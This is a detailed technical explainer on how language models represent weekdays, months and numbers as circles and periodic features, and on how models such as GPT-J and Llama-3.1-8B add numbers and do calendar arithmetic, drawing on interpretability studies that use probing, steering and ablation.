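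The derivation resembles the one for networks that learn an addition table, but in those networks any frequency works equally well when the cycle length is prime. Training on text favours the lowest frequency, which places neighbouring days next to each other on the circle.

### Tests on months

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this argument and test it on real text. They counted how often the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia occur within 16 words of each other. They then directly factorised a table very similar to the one above instead of running word2vec, because earlier work had shown that word2vec's training approximately computes this factorisation.

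The scores for pairs of months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. For this pattern, the theory predicts that on a long cycle the circle at frequency k has a radius proportional to

1/√(1 + (πσk)²)

where σ measures how slowly the score falls, in units of half a cycle. The predicted curve agreed well with the month vectors from Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. It typically missed the overall scale, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory rules out.

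The researchers had to leave out May when they computed the components of the Wikipedia vectors, because "may" is also a common verb. This problem did not arise with Gemma, because the prompt "The month of the year is May" makes the meaning clear.

Karkada and colleagues also changed the data by setting the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

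They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency depends on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the opposite, so these words provide enough information to place the months. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months recovered the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. In their model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference.

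Weekdays probably fit the symmetry less exactly, because people write about weekends differently from working days. Their circle is uneven but recognisable. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, where even spacing would be 51.4°.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different network. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text and then restore them. With 10,000 words compressed into 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December". This arrangement helps the network restore the lists, because "Christmas" is more likely to occur in a passage that contains "December".

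The circle in this network depends on having fewer dimensions than features. In a simplified experiment with twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction and the circle disappeared.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish these circles from the ones in networks trained on modular addition. Each pair of numbers occurs once in an addition table, so a circle in such a network has to come from the task, not from some numbers occurring together more often than others. In their own small network for modular addition, accuracy was 94% when they kept only the cosine and sine directions of the embedding, and 3% when they removed them.

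*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the co-occurrence argument to other kinds of symmetry. Its cyclic example is the months. For major and minor chords, the same mathematics predicts the circle of fifths.

All the proofs concern models simpler than a transformer, so for large language models the evidence is the match between predicted and measured shapes. That match is good evidence about where the circles come from, but it doesn't rule out that a model later uses them. The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that Mistral and Llama do read the starting day from them.

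### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved activations gradually from one day to another in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the months.

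They compared two routes between each pair of averages, one along the curve and one in a straight line. At 50 points on each route, they put the activation into the model and recorded the probability it gave each day.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The output probabilities also stayed closer on the curve to those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the average distance from those probabilities was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

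The reverse test gave a similar result. The researchers chose a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.)

This is causal evidence that the curve affects the output, but it concerns the end of the computation. The averages group questions by their answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to Wednesday's point. By layer 28 the model has largely worked out the answer, and steering changes which answer it gives, so the result is compatible with any method of addition.

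Steering along a curve also worked better than steering along a straight line for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the model's usual activations and doesn't require a cycle.

The weekday loop also appears in Gemma 2 2B, both in the model's activations and in the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates a model's MLP layers with a sparse set of features. The loop looked much cleaner in the transcoder's features than in the activations, but subtracting the average from each set of vectors removed most of the difference. This replication compared shapes and did not include steering.

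### Seven points or a continuous ring

A point between Monday and Tuesday on the circle might represent late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the weekday circle, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. When the researchers moved the day halfway towards its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle, derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday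 circle.

They also tried to fill the gaps in the circle by using sentences that were uncertain about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the direction of one of the two days.

Steering in the early layers changed the output in steps. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28 it changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The smooth change may just reflect layer 28 being close to the output, where small changes in the activations translate fairly directly into changes in the logits.

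Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, though a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those logits. They caution that weekdays are discrete by nature, so circles for other concepts, such as colours, may behave differently.

Their result is evidence against reading the circle as a continuous measure of time, but it doesn't rule out rotation, because adding whole days needs only seven positions.

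### The next day without general addition

A model can answer some calendar questions without a general method of addition. Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". Two of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for the answer. A head in layer 10 mainly copies the day in the prompt. A head in layer 9 raises the score of the next day, and it was the only head that ranked the correct day above the other six in all seven prompts.

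To test how few components are enough, the researchers removed almost everything except the first layer's MLP, the two heads, and the layer 9 MLP, which weakens the copied day. They also forced both heads to attend only to the day. The reduced model still gave the right answer for all seven days.

On a circle, moving to the next day is a turn of 51.4°, which takes a point (x, y) to

(0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

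The four coefficients are constants, so an attention head's fixed linear map could perform this turn. It could also map each of seven separate directions to its successor without using a circle. Either mechanism would explain what Gould and colleagues found. Adding an arbitrary number of days is harder because the coefficients then depend on the second input.

GPT-2 has a weekday circle and can name the next day, but it performs at chance when adding one to seven days. A circle in a model's representation therefore does not by itself show that the model computes by rotation. A Fourier circuit for weekdays would also need to represent the number of days added as an angle on the same cycle, with waves of period 7, 3.5 or 2.33. Fu and colleagues found that the strongest waves in number embeddings have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic better. *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes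 that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums in base 10.

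## How pretrained models add numbers with periodic features

The last digit of a sum wraps around, even though the sum itself doesn't. In 7 + 6 = 13, it passes 9 and starts again from 0. Finding the last digit is therefore addition modulo 10, which a network can do by rotation.

On a cycle of length 10, the five distinct frequencies have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A wave with any of these periods has the same value at 8, 18 and 108. The wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the waves with periods 5 and 2.5 give the remainder after division by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these two remainders together determine the last digit. A wave with period 7 doesn't help identify the last digit, because it has different values at 8 and 18.

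The numbers 8 and 108 have the same last digit, so a model also needs some measure of how large the answer is, such as a wave with a long period or a direction along which the activations grow in proportion to the number.

### One sum in waves

At period 10, adding 1 turns the angle by 36°. In 15 + 93, the number 15 is at 180° and 93 is at 108°. The angles add up to 288°, which is the position of every number that ends in 8. At period 2, both numbers are at 180°, so the angles add up to a full turn and the answer is even.

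At period 520, each step is only 0.69°. The number 15 is at 10.4° and 93 is at 64.4°, so the sum is at 74.8°, the position of 108. An error of 2° would turn 108 into 111, while at period 10 the same error is one eighteenth of a step. The slow wave therefore gives a rough size, which the fast waves can correct. If the rough size is 111 and the last digit is 8, the nearest match is 108. This works if the rough size is off by less than 5. An estimate of 114 would give 118.

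The table scores some candidates for 15 + 93 as the small circuit would, with six waves of equal height.

| Candidate | Periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 5.35 |
| 98 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 5.80 |
| 107 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| **108** | **4.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **6.00** |
| 109 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
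| 118 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 5.80 |

The strongest wrong answers are 98 and 118, while the neighbours 107 and 109 are much weaker. A model that adds this way should be off by ten more often than by one.

### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2 XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic features in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

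The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to get the model's best guess at that point. Between layers 20 and 30, that guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

They also applied the matrix to the output of each layer separately. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the attention heads in layer 40 favoured numbers with the right remainders after division by 5 and 10. Across all test questions, the scores from the last 15 layers had strong peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP layers also produced strong slow waves, but the attention layers did not. In the final logits for 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to single out 108.

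The researchers then removed either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones (periods below that) from the layers' outputs.

| Layers changed | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the different roles of slow and fast waves in the worked sum. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the errors were smaller than 6.

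Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly do the modular addition. The claim about MLP layers has strong support, but the claim about attention layers is less clear because the MLP layers' fast waves can partly replace those from attention. Removing the MLP layers' fast waves lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attention layers are intact, but by about 51 points when the attention layers' fast waves have already been removed.

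Similar waves appeared in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given four solved examples in the prompt but no further training. When these models gave wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of ten. The activations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are not public, so the researchers could examine only their errors, of which 87% to 100% were multiples of ten. These errors alone are weak evidence for waves, because adding column by column and forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is off by a multiple of ten.

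### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a single formula to three models' representations of numbers. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J (6B) answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its neurons have a simpler form than Llama's.

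The formula describes the residual stream at the number a as

a · L + sum over T of (cos(2πa/T) · C + sin(2πa/T) · S)

where T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. L is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and each period has its own pair of directions C and S. A line combined with one circle traces out a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the researchers call the full shape a generalised helix.

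One test of whether GPT-J uses this shape runs the model on a sum with a different first number, replaces the activations at that number with the formula's values for a, and measures how much this raises the logit of the answer to a + b.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The model's actual activations for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
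| Nine leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

With nine terms, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the actual activations. The line added little, probably because the wave with period 100 already indicates the size of numbers below 100. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the other 20%, but a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation vector.

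The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. On integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the same number of principal components.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation in GPT-J through three stages:

1. Eleven attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position of the prompt.
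2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, possibly with help from four more heads.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn the new helix into logits. Five heads also send it to the logits, after taking it mainly from earlier MLPs.

Looking only at what a layer writes can be misleading, because the layer may not have computed it. The five heads in the third stage produce periodic scores for the right answer, but they mostly pass on a result that MLPs have already computed. Some of the fast waves from attention layers in GPT-2 XL could also come from earlier MLPs, although nobody has tested this.

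At the last position, the nine-term formula for a + b preserved the answer better than 27 principal components in some layers. GPT-J can solve 80% of the problems with only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, when all other neurons are fixed at their averages. When each neuron's input was replaced with a fit made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of its performance. The fits relied mainly on a and b in layers 14 to 18, and on a + b in later layers.

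It remains unexplained how the neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. The researchers suspect that the neurons use the addition formulas for cosines and sines, a method they call the clock, but they could not isolate the products in these formulas within the model. The pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b from waves in a and b, so their evidence does not show which of the two GPT-J uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula for a + b preserved the answer less well than in GPT-J. The researchers suggest that Llama has additional methods, perhaps because each of its neurons multiplies two functions of its input.

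When GPT-J added two numbers incorrectly, its answer was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. The strongest wave in its logits usually has period 10, so numbers ten away from the correct answer also score high. The logits also tend to fall as the candidates get larger, which explains why the model is more often ten too low than ten too high. Forgotten carries don't explain the low answers, because the last digits of the two numbers did not add up to ten or more especially often in those cases.

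A model could add without periodic features by placing numbers along a line and adding their positions, but this requires great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still means a typical error of about 1.6, and picking the right whole number requires an error below 0.5.

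### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than with a single algorithm.

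The main example is 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama-3-8B. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the numbers, and each raises the logit of 158 slightly, so no single neuron has to identify 158 alone.

For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers sorted these neurons by rule. Some respond to a range of numbers, others to a remainder, a pattern of digits such as "ends in 2", or two equal inputs. For a rule that covers k prompts, the researchers took the k prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and counted how many of them the rule covers. The neuron counted as an example of the rule if the share was at least 60%, and 91% of the neurons met this threshold for at least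 one rule.

That figure is less impressive than it seems because half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron that responds at random would already reach about 50% for the rule "the first number is even". Narrower rules are much harder to match by chance.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. In tests on individual prompts, switching off neurons whose rules applied to the prompt's numbers hurt performance much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules.

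Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it could already do some arithmetic, to step 143,000. Its rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. On average across checkpoints, neurons that already followed their final rule provided 79% of the total contribution from rule-following neurons.

Rules and waves largely describe the same neurons. If a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with period 10 and a peak at 8, the neuron is most active for sums that end in 8, so it fits the rule "ends in 8". A wave with period 2 gives a rule for even numbers, and a slow wave or a line can give a rule for a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified their activations after it.

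Nikankin and colleagues also found rules for remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 11 and 13, which don't match any period in the helix. They consider Fourier features only a partial view of the mechanism.

The two accounts differ on what happens between the inputs and the answer. In a Fourier circuit, the neurons write the sum into a few shared directions, which later layers use. A bag of heuristics doesn't need a shared result, because each neuron can support its own set of answers directly. Ablating neurons by rule can't distinguish the two accounts, because neurons in a Fourier circuit also respond strongly to some sums and weakly to others, so removing the neurons most active for certain sums would also harm those sums most. The helix for a + b is direct evidence of a shared result in GPT-J. The fit is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, so separate rules are more plausible there.

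### Where the periodic features come from

On either account, some neurons have to detect the last digit, which is much easier if a weighted sum of the number's representation is enough to identify it.

Zhou and colleagues found that periodic features for addition come from pretraining on text. When they trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no periodic features. All its answers were within 2 of the correct sum, so it had learned to estimate the sum's size but not to reliably get the last digit right. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's embeddings and kept them fixed.

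Fu and colleagues distinguish two properties of number embeddings. Spectral convergence means that different models develop Fourier peaks at the same periods. Geometric convergence means that a linear classifier can also separate the numbers by their remainders.

Like the LSTM's embeddings, the counts of how often each number occurs in text have the first property but not the second. A linear probe can't recover a number's last digit from its count, because round numbers and small numbers are both common, and a high count could belong to either.

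As a constructed example, we can write each number as 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and place it on a line at position 5r + 31m. The number 47 is at 159, between 50 at 155 and 51 at 160. This mixes the last digits so thoroughly that the best linear classifier barely beats guessing. If we replace 31 with 0.03, 47 moves to 35.12 and 57 to 35.15, and each last digit has its own stretch of the line. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases because the average positions for the last digits are equally far apart.

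Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text to find out what produces geometric convergence. The table shows the scores of a linear probe for the last digit, where 0 means chance performance.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
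| Passages of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

All these models had nearly identical Fourier peaks. Last digits were readable only when the models had information about which words and other numbers occur near each number.

The architecture also affects the score. Two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored almost as well as the transformer. Adding transformer-style residual connections raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, has a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a newer optimiser, and 72.1 with AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

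Probes can also read digits from models trained only on addition, depending on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Llama 3's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. When a model adds 123,456 and 200,789, the last token of the answer should be 245, because 456 + 789 = 1,245 and the 1 carries over. Each token of the answer therefore wraps around at 1,000, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to nine digits, and probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around and the probes stayed near chance. Zhou and colleagues used single-token numbers when they trained GPT-2 XL from random weights, which may be why it developed no periodic features.

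The number base determines which periods appear. After a model was trained on addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers that share no factor.

Probes for a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98 on eight pretrained models, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The probe for division by 7 scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3 but near or below chance on the other seven models, including Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B's number embeddings therefore show no general sign of the cycle of seven that a weekday circuit would need, although the model could still learn the positions of a few small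 numbers individually.

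## How Llama-3.1-8B works out weekdays, months and hours

Two methods would give the right answer to "What month is six months after August?" The first is the small circuit's rotation. On a circle of period 12 with January at 30°, August is at 240°, and adding six months turns it another 180° to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for February. The second method treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

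In May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, several of whom worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second method. They found that it adds in base 10 for weekdays, months and hours, with neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums such as "6+8=". They had considered rotation with a period of 7, 12 or 24 the natural hypothesis, because the model represents weekdays, months and hours on circles.

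The two methods differ in their intermediate results. "Six months after August" and "one month after January" are both February, so a rotation takes the model to the same point for both. If the model instead adds first and converts the sum to a month later, its intermediate result is 14 for the first question and 2 for the second.

### Questions that pass the end of the cycle

The researchers asked about every starting point and every offset from one step to two full cycles. The sum sometimes goes past the end of the cycle, as in three months after November (11 + 3 = 14). The table shows the model's accuracy.

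| Task | Questions | All | Sum within the cycle | Sum past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

Rotation works the same way from any starting point, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. Errors on questions that go past the end of the cycle are therefore evidence against rotation, but weaker evidence than the table suggests, because these questions also have longer offsets on average. For offsets of at most one cycle, the published percentages imply that the model still answers 67% of these questions correctly for months, 89% for weekdays and 94% for hours. Only months show a large drop at these offsets. For sums beyond two cycles, accuracy falls to between 18% and 31% in all three tasks.

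### Finding the layer where the model adds

Ordinary patching copies a whole activation vector, which has 4,096 numbers in this model, so it moves everything the vector holds. Distributed alignment search looks for a few directions that hold a single quantity, such as the starting month. For the starting month, it works like this:

1. Take two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April".
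2. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the part of its activation that lies in a small subspace with the corresponding part from the first prompt.
3. If the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the subspace so that this answer becomes more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

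If h is the activation for the second prompt, h′ the activation for the first, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the patched activation is

h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task, at every layer, both before and after the MLP. They patched at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and used subspaces of up to 8 or 16 dimensions. The best results at layer 18 were:

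| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the layer 18 MLP, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, so the researchers can no longer change the month separately. They can now swap the answer, which suggests that this MLP combines the starting month and the offset. Patching whole activations gave a consistent timeline, in which the offset reaches the last token at layer 15 and the starting point appears to follow by layer 18, just before the MLP. In ordinary addition, the two numbers never separate cleanly, but the sum appears at the same place as in the calendar tasks.

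The researchers measured accuracy on 512 pairs held out of training, but those pairs contain the same questions as the training pairs. The model answers only 70 of the weekday questions correctly, and all 4,096 weekday pairs come from those 70. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on questions not used in the search.

If the model rotated around a weekday circle, that circle should be present at the last token by layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the circular probe that Engels and colleagues had used, which searches the five leading principal components. They found a circle throughout the layers at the word for the starting day, month or hour, but at the last token they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available for patching. The probe would miss a circle in directions with less variance,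 so this result on its own is only weak evidence against rotation.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

A more direct test moves the result of an ordinary sum into a calendar question. The researchers ran the model on "6+8=", saved the part of the activation in the answer subspaces for addition and months, and patched it into an unrelated month question. If the two-step account is right, the later layers should receive 14 and convert it to February.

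At layer 18, the patch worked in at least 40% of cases for every calendar task. For months, it worked about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. The patched model didn't answer "14" to a question about months, so the later layers had converted the number.

The reverse patch suggests that the model holds the ordinary sum during a calendar question. When the researchers moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, which is 8 + 6. The patch never raised the probability of a month's name. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, produced different numbers. That is hard to reconcile with rotation on a circle of period 12, where 9 and 21 are the same point.

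This patch gave the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 higher, in just over 60% of cases. Patching in "six months after August", for example, raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. The researchers suggest this happens because the sums in calendar questions are too small for the model to need to represent the hundreds digit. The model's main periods for numbers are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which is consistent with this explanation.

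The same method can locate errors. The model gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but patching its result into an addition prompt can still produce 30, the correct sum. For month questions the model got wrong, 63% of patches produced the correct sum. This is about the same rate as for month questions in general, so many of the wrong answers probably arise in converting the sum to a month rather than in the addition.

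### The numbering of the weekdays

Months match their calendar numbers in these experiments, but weekdays do not. Patching weekday questions into addition prompts produces numbers consistently 4 higher than they would be if Monday were 1. The model seems to count Monday as 5, so that "five days after Thursday" becomes 8 + 5 = 13, which it would then have to convert to Tuesday. Yet in the steering experiments below, the results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2.

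Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays. One possible reason is that people disagree about which day comes first, so the days have no standard numbers in text. Their evidence that the model uses its addition neurons for weekdays is much stronger than their evidence about which number it gives each day.

### Steering with waves learned from addition

To find out how the model represents the sum, the researchers trained probes only on ordinary addition. For every period T up to 150, they trained one probe to predict cos(2πn/T) and another to predict sin(2πn/T) from the activation at the last token, where n is the sum. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these periods suit a decimal system.

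These probes, which were not trained on the month, weekday or hour tasks, also found circles in those tasks at layer 18. The researchers then used the probes to change the model's answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. They moved the activation from the position of 7 to the position of 6 at every period. At period 10, for example, they moved it from 252° to 216°. If the model converts this sum to a month, its answer should change from July to June.

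Averaged over all questions, the most likely answer followed the chosen sum in every task. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that later layers respond to decimal waves when producing the name of a month.

However, the effect required circles ten times as large as those the model produces by itself. Steering also largely failed for "three months after January", though it mostly worked for "seven months after January". Goodfire's own account of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles. An activation this far outside the normal range can show that the later layers are able to use these directions, but not how much they rely on them at normal strength. Other directions may carry information about the sum that a normal-sized change doesn't override.

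### Twenty-eight neurons

In the small transformer for addition modulo 113, most neurons belong to groups that each handle one frequency. Feucht and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama, but with decimal periods.

They selected neurons by what they write, measuring how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the answer subspace R for addition:

score = length of the part of d inside R / length of d

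A random vector would typically score about 0.06 against a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space. Only 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. With the subspaces for the calendar tasks, 16 neurons passed the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

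To test these 28 neurons, the researchers switched them off, reversed the sign of their activations, or switched off all the other neurons in that MLP. The calendar results below are for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 left in the MLP | The 28 switched off | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
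| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. Without them, the model still gets half of the hour questions right, about twelve times the rate for guessing, so other layers must also contribute. The experiment doesn't identify those layers.

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than switching them off, because it turns each group's contribution halfway round its circle. For a sum of 14, the wave at period 10 then indicates a last digit of 9 while the wave at period 20 still indicates 4, so the later layers receive contradictory information instead of none.

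When only the 28 neurons remain, most of the extra mistakes in addition occur when both numbers are large. The researchers suspect that their threshold left out some neurons with long periods.

Switching off the 28 neurons also lowered accuracy on all six alternative wordings of the prompt. The model's overall ability depends heavily on the wording. It gives the correct month in only 19% of questions about when a pregnant woman will give birth, compared with 81% for the standard question.

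### Four hours after 18:00

Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the plane that the probes found for that period. Each period therefore has its own group of neurons. The output vectors of different groups are perpendicular, so the groups don't interfere with each other.

For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The table gives the angles for exact rotation at four of the periods.

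| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Possible sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Every even number |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

For this question, the researchers drew every neuron's output vector in each plane, scaled by its activation, and added the vectors. The sum pointed approximately towards the position of 22.

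The four periods leave 2, 22, 42 and 62 as possible sums, and each corresponds to a different hour. Period 50 can separate them, because 2 is at 14.4° on that circle, 22 at 158.4°, 42 at 302.4° and 62 at 86.4°. Some neurons selected for the hour task have this period.

For weekdays, the researchers steered only periods 2, 5 and 10, which together give just the last digit of the sum. The sums 3 and 13 share a last digit, but if Monday is 1, then 3 is Wednesday and 13 is Saturday. The model must use other information to tell them apart.

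### How a neuron reads both inputs

Llama's neurons are suited to multiplication. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up projection. It applies a smooth version of the ReLU to the gate and multiplies the result by the up projection.

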